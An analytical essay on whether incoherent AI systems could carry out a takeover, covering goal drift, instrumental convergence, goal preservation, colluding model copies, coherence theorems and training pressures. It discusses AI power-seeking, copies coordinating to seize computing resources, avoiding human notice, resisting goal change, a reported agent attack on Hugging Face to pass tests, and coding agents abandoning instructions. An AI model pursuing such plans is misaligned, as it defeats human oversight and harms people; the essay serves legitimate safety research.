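Conflicting preferences can disrupt a plan when they concern its results, but are harmless to it when they concern something else. If a purchasing agent prefers full control of the budget to shared control, shared control to none, and none to full control, it may gain full control, give it up and start again.

A change of goal need not have this effect. Suppose the agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, changes daily. It wants full shelves on Monday, cheap deliveries on Tuesday, clean lorries on Wednesday, then full shelves again on Thursday. Money and computing power would help with all three goals, even though an observer might well call this agent a hot mess. If the agent gains one unit of resources every day and saves it, it has 90 units after 90 days, as many as an agent that wanted full shelves throughout.

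Now replace clean lorries with a goal of returning decisions to the staff, which leads the agent to undo one day's progress whenever it has that goal. Every three days it gains two units and loses one, so after 90 days it has 30 units, a third as many as before. If half of its goals undo a day's progress, it ends up where it began. In general, if *u* is the share of days on which it undoes a day's progress,

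Pace = 1 − 2u

where 1 is the pace of an agent that never undoes anything. If the goals change at random instead of in a fixed order, these figures are averages, and a typical result after 90 days differs from them by about nine units. An agent with no progress on average could still get some way ahead by luck.

The formula assumes that a hostile goal can undo only one day's work. But a goal of being honest with the warehouse's owners could undo everything at once, because the agent would tell them what it had been doing. If the agent had this goal every third day, the plan would last two days. The content of the conflicting goals can therefore matter more than how often they change.

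The example also assumes that the agent saves what it gains. If it foresees that its goal will change, it has a reason to spend instead. Suppose it can spend one unit on full shelves today, or invest the unit and have two on a later day that it cannot choose. There is only a one-in-three chance that it will want full shelves on that day, so by today's standards the investment is worth 2/3 of a unit, less than the one unit it could spend now. Saving would be better only if the investment more than tripled. Resources that are useful for different goals can accumulate even as the agent's goal changes, but an agent with foresight may spend them first, or try to stop its goal from changing.

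This is an extreme case of goal drift, but some writers think that all intelligent systems are somewhat like this. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people and other animals have values that influence their decisions in particular contexts, such as fear, play and friendship, rather than unchanging final goals. It predicts that powerful AI systems will be similar and concludes that arguments about instrumental goals need rethinking.

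According to one reply to the essay, an agent's goals may indeed depend on context, but the agent will increasingly keep them from obstructing one another. It could do this without combining them into a single utility function. In the warehouse example, *u* would approach zero while the goals stayed different. If this prediction is right, lacking a fixed final goal would do little to stop an agent from gaining power.

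Another reply is that an agent with loosely organised values could build a separate system that pursues one fixed goal. The essay's author answers that nobody knows how to design such a system, because developers can only create capable AI systems by training them. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent will build one soon, but not to doubt that a more capable AI system could eventually do so.

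### Does power serve every goal?

Progress adds up in the warehouse example because resources help with all of the agent's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals: their own survival, the preservation of their goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. This much broader claim is known as *instrumental convergence*.

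Carlsmith gives the example of an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simple AI agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders received rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams nevertheless learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith stresses that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim about many advanced systems and does not follow from the meaning of "agent".

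In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes we know nothing about what she wants. Her desires are a function D that gives each possible world W a number for how well it satisfies her. We draw these numbers independently and at random, with no bias towards any world. She then chooses the act A with the highest expected utility, Σ P_A(W) × D(W), where P_A(W) is the probability of W if she does A.

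Gallow proves that, for any two acts, randomly drawn desires are equally likely to favour either one. This includes a choice between acquiring resources and doing something else. He finds only three general biases:

- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. With normally distributed desires, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²). This is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.5 for one with four equally likely results. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best of several.
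- She often tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and certainly end up with *a*. If her liking for each of these three results comes from the same distribution, the best of the three involves keeping her desires two times out of three.
- She tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If someone offers her five prizes one at a time and she can take only one, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so she is likely to wait.

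An option that leaves more choices for later may not help an agent survive or gain power. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. The bias towards later choices favours roulette. When asked about plans to seek power, Gallow replied that two of the biases conflict, because more plans begin by gaining power but the results of those plans are less predictable. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

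His result weakens the example of the changing goals if we also choose those goals at random. Suppose we draw three goals independently, each equally likely to favour gaining a unit of resources or giving one up. All three favour gaining it in one case out of eight, and exactly two do in three cases out of eight. In the other half of the cases, the agent loses resources over time.

But developers do not draw an AI system's goals at random. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument and acknowledges that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task. Most commercial work that companies train AI systems to do requires money, computing power or access to other systems, so goals learned from it may overlap far more than random ones. To predict what a system with changing goals would do, we need to know which goals it has. Gallow similarly concludes that the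 danger is a matter for empirical research.

He also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one, because he would rather have the time. Carlsmith agrees that starting a billion-dollar company makes little sense for most people, but says most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. Both examples imply that whether an agent seeks power depends on how much the agent would have to give up and how likely the attempt would be to succeed.

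*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) supports this view with another formal analysis. It finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, but notes that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This suggests that the early steps of a takeover may be the hardest to sustain for an agent whose goals keep changing. The last step, when success is close, could make sense under all of those goals, while the first might be worth the risk under only some of them.

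Even a lasting desire for power may have limits. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every competitor, partly because they may also care about people in other countries. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that two existing accounts of promotion don't support the dangerous version of his conclusion. These objections count against predicting a takeover from intelligence alone, but they are much weaker when we already know that a system has goals that controlling people would help it achieve.

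### Would an agent protect its goal?

If rational agents always protected their goals, a system whose goals changed daily might soon stop changing them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires agents to protect their goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to do what its current goal requires.

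A critic illustrates the argument with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day but does not press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting a goal she has. The critic replies that she made her mistake on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and needed to press the button to get one. Southan and his co-authors answer that it is not irrational for an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes.

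Much of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on LessWrong, one commenter distinguished two ways in which an agent could score the future:

Score by today's goal = Σₜ V₀(sₜ)

Score by each day's own goal = Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world on day *t*, V₀ is how well a state satisfies the goal the agent has now, and Vₜ is how well it satisfies the goal the agent will have on day *t*. Suppose two actions both produce ten paperclips today, but one also changes the agent's goal from paperclips to cakes. An agent that scores the whole future by today's goal will avoid the change, because it would make fewer paperclips later. An agent that scores each day by that day's goal may prefer the change if the new goal is easier to achieve. An extremely short-sighted agent, which counts only today, will be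 indifferent between the two actions.

Gallow's agent tends to keep her desires because she judges the future by the desires she has now. Southan accepts that real AI systems might judge it the same way, for example because training gave them preferences of that kind. He and his co-authors claim only that instrumental rationality by itself would not lead an agent to preserve its goals. They don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

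Goal drift could still block a takeover, but not reliably. An agent whose goals change could lose interest in its plan halfway through without being irrational. But if its new goal also benefits from power, the agent can continue the plan even if it never protected its original goal.

### Mistakes that end the plan

Random mistakes are most likely to block a plan at steps that the agent cannot retry. If an agent picks its own best option nine times in ten and notices when a step fails, it has a 99.9% chance of completing the step in three independent attempts, but only a 90% chance in one.

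The number of attempts an agent gets often depends on whether people oppose it. An agent can redo a calculation that fails in private and lose only time, but if people notice a failure, they may remove the agent's access, which prevents every later step. Action instability therefore offers the most protection where people are watching and can respond, and much less where the agent can repeat a failed step unnoticed.

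### Do copies need to share a goal?

A company can run many copies of one AI model, and the copies' unintended goals may differ. One of the hot-mess paper's authors saw this as an advantage of inconsistent failures. How much it protects against a takeover depends on how the copies handle their differences.

The arithmetic for changing goals also applies to copies. If one copy in three undoes as much as each of the others achieves, the group makes progress at a third of the full pace. But copies exist at the same time and can make agreements. Suppose three copies want control of the same computing centre for different purposes. Each has a 1% chance of gaining it alone. Together they have a 30% chance and would divide it equally, which gives each an expected share of 10% instead of 1%. Each copy does better by cooperating if it values a third of the centre at about a third of the whole and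 expects the others to keep the agreement.

The copies therefore need a shared interest in the next step and some way to divide what they gain, but not a shared final goal. Agreement becomes much harder if one copy's goal is to prevent what another wants. A single copy could also end the attempt by reporting the others to people.

Carlsmith's argument allows for a group of this kind. He asks whether power-seeking by many systems could add up to disempowering humanity, and he lists illicit coordination between AI systems as an example of power-seeking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated even though each had its own task. But nearly all of them were trying to pass the same kind of test, so the attack is not evidence that copies with opposed goals would cooperate.

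### Effective capability

Sohl-Dickstein recognised in his 2023 essay that a more intelligent agent might be less coherent and still achieve more. He suggested that the capability an agent can actually apply to an objective is roughly a product:

Effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

Suppose an old system has 100 units of total capability and applies 80% of it coherently, while a new system has 400 units and applies 40% coherently. The new system's effective capability is 160 units, twice the old system's 80. On this account, a fall in coherence is reassuring only if it outweighs the rise in capability. Sohl-Dickstein called for experiments to measure the net effect.

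A commenter on LessWrong replied that the usual arguments about AI risk still hold if we replace "intelligence" with the product of intelligence and coherence. Developers train AI systems to get things done, so they select for intelligence and coherence together. A system that could not direct its abilities at a task would struggle to take over the world, but it would also struggle to compete in the market, and possibly in training.

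The reply is convincing for tasks that developers train agents to do, but it is less clear that the same pressure produces coherence elsewhere. A company may reward an agent for finishing a week of programming, while nothing in its training rewards keeping a hidden plan going for a year. The skills may carry over, since both tasks require an agent to track its progress and recover from setbacks, but success at programming does not prove that the agent could sustain such a plan.

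Another commenter rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the point of view of amoebas. An amoeba might reason that humans are inconsistent and self-defeating, and so pose little threat to amoebas. Yet people routinely kill amoebas with soap and bleach, usually without noticing. The commenter concluded that greater coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causing harm. A large enough difference in power can outweigh a lot of incoherence, and nobody has shown how quickly coherence would have to fall to cancel out the growth in power.

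This is a good argument about harm in general, but weaker evidence about strategic takeovers. People who clean a kitchen have no plan to rule amoebas, and amoebas could not notice such a plan or organise against it. The comparison mostly illustrates accidental damage by a more powerful species, which is close to the industrial accidents that Sohl-Dickstein expected.

People have carried out coups and conquests despite changing their minds, quarrelling with their allies and making foolish mistakes. Several commenters therefore argued that human levels of coherence would be enough for an AI takeover, and that the system would not have to be "supercoherent", Sohl-Dickstein's word for a system far more coherent than any person or human institution. This seems to answer the claim that a takeover needs single-minded pursuit of one goal. But people who seized power usually had human-level abilities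 in every part of the task, including remembering who their enemies were. An AI system could be as coherent as a person on average and still lack an ability that its plan required.

The product formula uses a single fraction for the whole system, so it cannot represent this possibility. An agent that wastes half its capability on contradictory opinions about art has a fraction of 0.5 but still has everything it needs for its plan. Another agent might apply 99% of its capability coherently and still fail because the remaining 1% includes its knowledge of who can switch it off.

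### Relative and absolute coherence

A commenter on RobertM's critique of the 2026 hot-mess paper proposed a more useful distinction between relative and absolute coherence. *Relative coherence* is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. *Absolute coherence* is the ability to make many things work together at all.

The commenter's examples show how relative coherence can fall while capability rises. Google was probably more coherent in this sense when it employed fewer than ten people, but it can do far more now. A student who learns a textbook superficially can solve new problems but connects the new knowledge poorly to everything else they know. A baby has perhaps five possible actions and directs nearly all of them at food and sleep. An adult has far more abilities, but many of them are badly coordinated.

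Suppose a small system has 10 abilities and can combine 9 of them in a plan, while a large system has 1,000 and can combine 600. The small system has higher relative coherence (90% versus 60%), but the large one can carry out plans that need far more abilities than the small one has. Sohl-Dickstein's raters may well have been judging something like relative coherence when they ranked more intelligent entities as less coherent. If so, we can infer little from their rankings about which of those entities could carry out a long plan.

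A takeover requires absolute coherence, but only among the parts of the system that the plan uses. The large system's other 400 abilities could be completely disordered without protecting anyone, provided that the plan does not need them and they do not interfere with it. Conversely, a system could be well organised in almost every respect and still be unable to take over, because its plans always left out the people who could stop it.

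## Would a more capable AI system lose its incoherence, and which kind first?

Even if incoherence would stop a present-day AI system from taking over, that protection would end if more capable systems became coherent. According to a well-known argument, they will. An agent that others can exploit through money pumps or Dutch books loses things it values, so both the agent and its developers have a reason to make it more coherent. Many writers on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced systems will act as expected-utility maximisers, and some add that these systems will pursue their goals in dangerous ways.

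### Which theorems concern beliefs and which concern preferences

The argument often relies on "coherence theorems". These are supposed to show that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit expected-utility theory is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley denies in *There are no coherence theorems* that any theorem shows this, and goes through the usual candidates:

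| Result | Subject | Link to avoidable losses |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch book argument | Probabilities | Incoherent probabilities allow a sure loss |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief | None |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over gambles | None |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences, which also determine the agent's probabilities | None |
| Complete class theorem | Policies for acting on observations | Some policies are dominated, but the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences |

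The Dutch book argument doesn't constrain preferences, so an agent could have perfectly coherent probabilities and still have cyclic preferences. None of these results covers unstable actions, because they all assume that the agent acts on its beliefs and preferences.

Money pumps are meant to provide the missing argument about preferences, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley's example is an agent with a gap in its preferences, such as the purchasing agent when it cannot rank a greener contract against a more reliable one. Gustafsson's pair of swaps could leave it with a slightly worse version of the greener contract. The agent can prevent this by adopting a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap, without having to act against any of its preferences.

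The policy helps an agent with cyclic preferences less. It would end the cycle of trades, but only by making the agent refuse a trade it prefers. Thornley's argument so mainly shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking all its options, and it gives little reason to think that real conflicts between preferences would last.

### Does coherence make an agent pursue goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step of the argument. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so an agent that twitches on the ground could be perfectly coherent if it wanted to make exactly those twitches. Coherence therefore doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts this as a matter of logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument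 technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without making it certain. She also points out that an agent is not necessarily coherent inside just because an observer can explain its behaviour as coherent. In her example, an assistant program accepts a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these two goals differently in each comparison, it is paying $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. It then has a reason to change, even if an observer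 could explain its choices as coherent.

Grace expects an agent that changes for this reason to end up close to where it started, with less internal conflict. Its behaviour would usually become more goal-directed because it would waste less. Two drivers who want to go to different places and keep swapping seats will travel less far in either direction than one driver would.

The argument works only if something inside the agent corresponds to a preference. Grace accepts that if a system has only tendencies to behave in certain ways, coherence arguments don't obviously apply to it. She also doesn't know how strong the force toward coherence is, and people have not become coherent despite having had hundreds of thousands of years to do so.

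### Would an incoherent agent want to change?

In a footnote, Grace also doubts whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that in practice such creatures often do. Suppose the purchasing agent treats a pallet of stock as worth exactly 100 in some trades and exactly 200 in others. It will pay 200 for a pallet and then sell it for 100. It loses 100 but is content with both trades, and it would be equally content to make them in the opposite direction and gain 100. By its own standards, then, 100 and 200 are worth the same, so it is hard to say why it should regard the loss as a mistake, or why it should become more coherent rather than less.

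Only preferences have this problem. An agent that steadily wants full shelves has a clear reason to correct inconsistent probabilities and to stop ordering the wrong load, because both errors leave shelves empty. Almost any goal gives an agent the same kind of reason. But when an agent's goals conflict, it may have no further goal to judge between them.

The agent's owners can still want to correct it. If they value money consistently, they lose 100 every time it makes the first pair of trades. Grace lists three ways coherence arguments could affect AI systems: agents may reform themselves, designers or training may make them more coherent, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Only the first requires the agent to object to its own preferences.

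These pressures need not make an agent completely coherent, and complete coherence has drawbacks. An agent that keeps track of just 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states of the world to consider, so it would have to simplify. Effort that goes into consistency also can't go into other defences, and a perfectly coherent agent can still believe a fraudster's lies.

Successful institutions tolerate some incoherence too. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if every director has a consistent ranking. If one director ranks three contracts XYZ from best to worst, another YZX and a third ZXY, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards in competitive markets have kept majority voting, presumably because the cycles do little harm or the voting has other benefits. The pressure on an AI system to become coherent is likely to be strongest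 where inconsistency often puts it at a disadvantage, which depends a great deal on how developers train it.

### What training rewards

Training may reduce the three kinds of incoherence at different rates. Training to predict rewards consistent beliefs where inconsistency makes predictions less accurate, and training on long tasks rewards steady action. Both may do little to give a system the same final goals in unrelated tasks.

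Part of the argument that a more capable system would lose its incoherent beliefs is mathematical. Suppose a forecaster gives a delivery a 0.7 probability of arriving and a 0.6 probability of not arriving, and training penalises it by the sum of the squared errors on both answers. If the delivery arrives, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and if not, it is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, would lower the penalty in both cases, to 0.405 and 0.605.

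But this guarantee covers only the two answers together. If the delivery arrives, the forecaster's answer to the first question is worse at 0.55 than it was at 0.7. This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues made a model's forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate. Language models also learn to predict text by writers who contradict one another, so a model can predict well by continuing each text in line with its writer's views. Training also doesn't reward a model for connecting beliefs that no prediction uses together. For example, the models that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses had little need for a precise belief about gravity.

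Harder tasks may require more of these connections. The pseudonymous tsvibt (2022), in *Counting-down vs counting-up coherence*, compares an undeveloped mind to an octopus whose arms mostly deal with their own surroundings. Someone holding a lopsided object may adjust their grip to its uneven weight, but then put it on a table and push it too far over the edge because it looks symmetrical. As a mind grows, it uses more of its knowledge in more contexts. tsvibt argues that if a mind can do extremely difficult things, whatever integrated it that well probably won't stop working at exactly that level.

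Long tasks put more direct pressure on an AI system to act reliably, because small gains in accuracy per step add up over many steps. An agent also has to keep the same goal throughout the task. A commenter on the hot-mess critique imagines a model that picks an objective at random and then pursues it competently. If the model forgets its choice, it may pick another objective the next day, and it will achieve little despite its abilities. Training that rewards finished work should discourage this kind of switching.

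Training has less reason to make goals agree across tasks. Suppose a company trains one agent both to run a warehouse and to answer legal questions, and scores the two jobs separately:

Total reward = R(warehouse) + R(legal)

Suppose the agent pursues full shelves in the warehouse and customer approval in the legal office, and each goal earns the highest possible reward for its job. A single goal for both jobs could not earn more. The agent might rank outcomes inconsistently if it had to trade full shelves against approval, but training never includes that choice. That would change if the two jobs shared a budget, or if developers deliberately trained the agent to apply one set of values everywhere. Training might also favor a single goal because one may be simpler to learn than two.

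### How the evidence on larger models fits

The results for assigned tasks fit the hypothesis well. The time horizons METR measures have lengthened, larger models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment completed more turns without a mistake, and newer agents in the investment simulation mostly kept their assigned goals under pressure. Hägele and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and error-incoherence, but error-incoherence doesn't measure how steadily a model acts overall.

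The evidence on beliefs is weaker and comes mostly from comparing different models at one time. Forecasters that were more consistent on several of Paleka's checks also tended to be more accurate. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the strongest models acted on much the same belief however the researchers worded the decision. Neither result shows that prediction training made the models more consistent.

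Preferences are the hardest case for the hypothesis. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models' rankings of outcomes as unrelated as kayaks and global poverty, although no obvious training task requires such comparisons. These rankings may depend on knowledge about which outcomes people consider better, and training on text may make that knowledge more consistent. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did not work harder for outcomes they ranked highly supports this explanation. But the explanation could also be a convenient excuse for a hypothesis that predicted the wrong trend. The trend isn't uniform, since GPT-5.4 was less coherent than its smaller version on the value-ladder test.

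A better test would give successive models unrelated long tasks in which they could give up some of the assigned result for other outcomes, and check whether later models made these trades at more consistent rates across tasks. If they did so without being trained to, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

### Are laboratories training coherent optimisers?

In the hot-mess paper, Hägele and colleagues expect coherence to take work. They argue that the number of constraints needed to keep a system moving steadily towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which its state can vary. Developers have to train a language model both to act as an optimiser and to pursue the goals people intend, and the researchers think it is unclear which property will be more robust as models grow.

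RobertM replies in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already doing this work, because they are trying hard to build systems that reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods. One commenter found it ridiculous to suggest that agents were becoming less coherent in an industry so eager to score higher on METR's chart. Another conceded that developers could in principle improve a system at everything except breaking new problems into familiar ones. Such a system would be better than most people at most tasks but unable to solve anything new, which is the opposite of what the industry wants.

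A co-author of the paper replied that RobertM had confused the total amount of error with how it divides into bias and variance. Laboratories work very hard to reduce the total, he wrote, but make no meaningful effort to change how the remaining error divides. He said smarter models will get better at optimising the outcomes their training rewarded, and asked what their failures will look like when they miss the right target.

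The critics have the stronger case about takeover, because reducing an agent's total error makes its mistakes rarer, and a long plan is more likely to succeed when mistakes are rare. But the reply is still a fair answer to anyone who infers from a system's better performance that its remaining failures will be consistent.

Training may unintentionally change how much of a model's error comes from variance rather than bias. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever distinguished the better attempts from the worse ones. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, and each attempt scores 1 or 0, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when it succeeds half the time and 0 when it always fails. The model can learn from the differences between attempts in the first case, but in the second there are none.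 This kind of training may therefore remove unstable failures before consistent ones, which would lower error-incoherence. In the team's small imitation-trained models, bias instead fell faster than variance, so the effect probably depends on the training method.

### Systems that correct themselves

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) acknowledged that the hot-mess trend could break down at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form organisations with a mission. He also suggested that living creatures seemed more coherent than equally intelligent machine-learning models because evolution keeps gains in intelligence only when they improve survival and reproduction. Training that rewards a model's practical success might eventually have a similar effect.

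A commenter under RobertM's post pointed out that self-correction may not be worth the effort. Suppose an agent uses 60% of its working time effectively and could raise this to 90% by spending 20 hours reorganising itself. If it has 100 hours, it gets 0.9 × 80 = 72 effective hours by reorganising and 60 by carrying on. With only 30 hours, it gets 9 by reorganising and 18 by carrying on. Reorganising is worthwhile only if the agent expects to work for more than 60 hours. The commenter similarly expected agents with more open-ended goals to put more effort into their own coherence at the start.

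Sohl-Dickstein proposed that if intelligence and coherence began to increase together, people should worry more about systems that single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal. To use this as a warning sign, we would need to specify the kind of coherence. Developers are paying for steadier performance on assigned tasks, and it has been improving for years. It would be more worrying if a system began to pursue the same unassigned outcome in unrelated tasks, or changed its own notes and instructions to make its goals agree. Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherence was less likely to surprise people because it would be obvious at every stage of development, but this could stop being true if a system corrected its own incoherence after deployment.

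### Which values would the agent keep?

Consistency alone does not determine which values would survive. The purchasing agent can break its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, which leaves it with the ranking XYZ, YZX or ZXY. Grace expects agents to end up close to where they started, but that does not help to choose between these rankings, because each keeps two of the original preferences. The expectation is more useful when the possible outcomes differ by degree. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin.

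An agent that designs its successor faces the same choice and may dislike every option. Suppose it prefers Z to X but builds a successor that ranks X above Y and Y above Z. The successor will pay to exchange Z for X, which makes things worse by the first agent's standards. The agent may therefore prefer to leave the cycle in place.

The timing of the correction could also matter. The agent whose goal changes daily between full shelves, cheap deliveries and returning decisions to the staff might gain the ability to rewrite itself. If it judges the future by that day's goal, it may then make that goal permanent. On two days out of three, that would be a goal it could achieve better with more resources. If all three goals were active at once, the agent might instead settle on a compromise between them. The compromise could preserve the staff's right to make decisions, or give it up to better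 serve the other two goals.

Grace thinks that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and become more consistent and shrewd in pursuing them. If so, greater coherence would be no reason to expect kinder goals. Strongly trained values may have an advantage when goals conflict, since coding agents were much more likely to abandon their instructions in order to protect security and privacy than to abandon security and privacy in order to follow instructions. However, those agents were choosing between values during a task and could not rewrite them.
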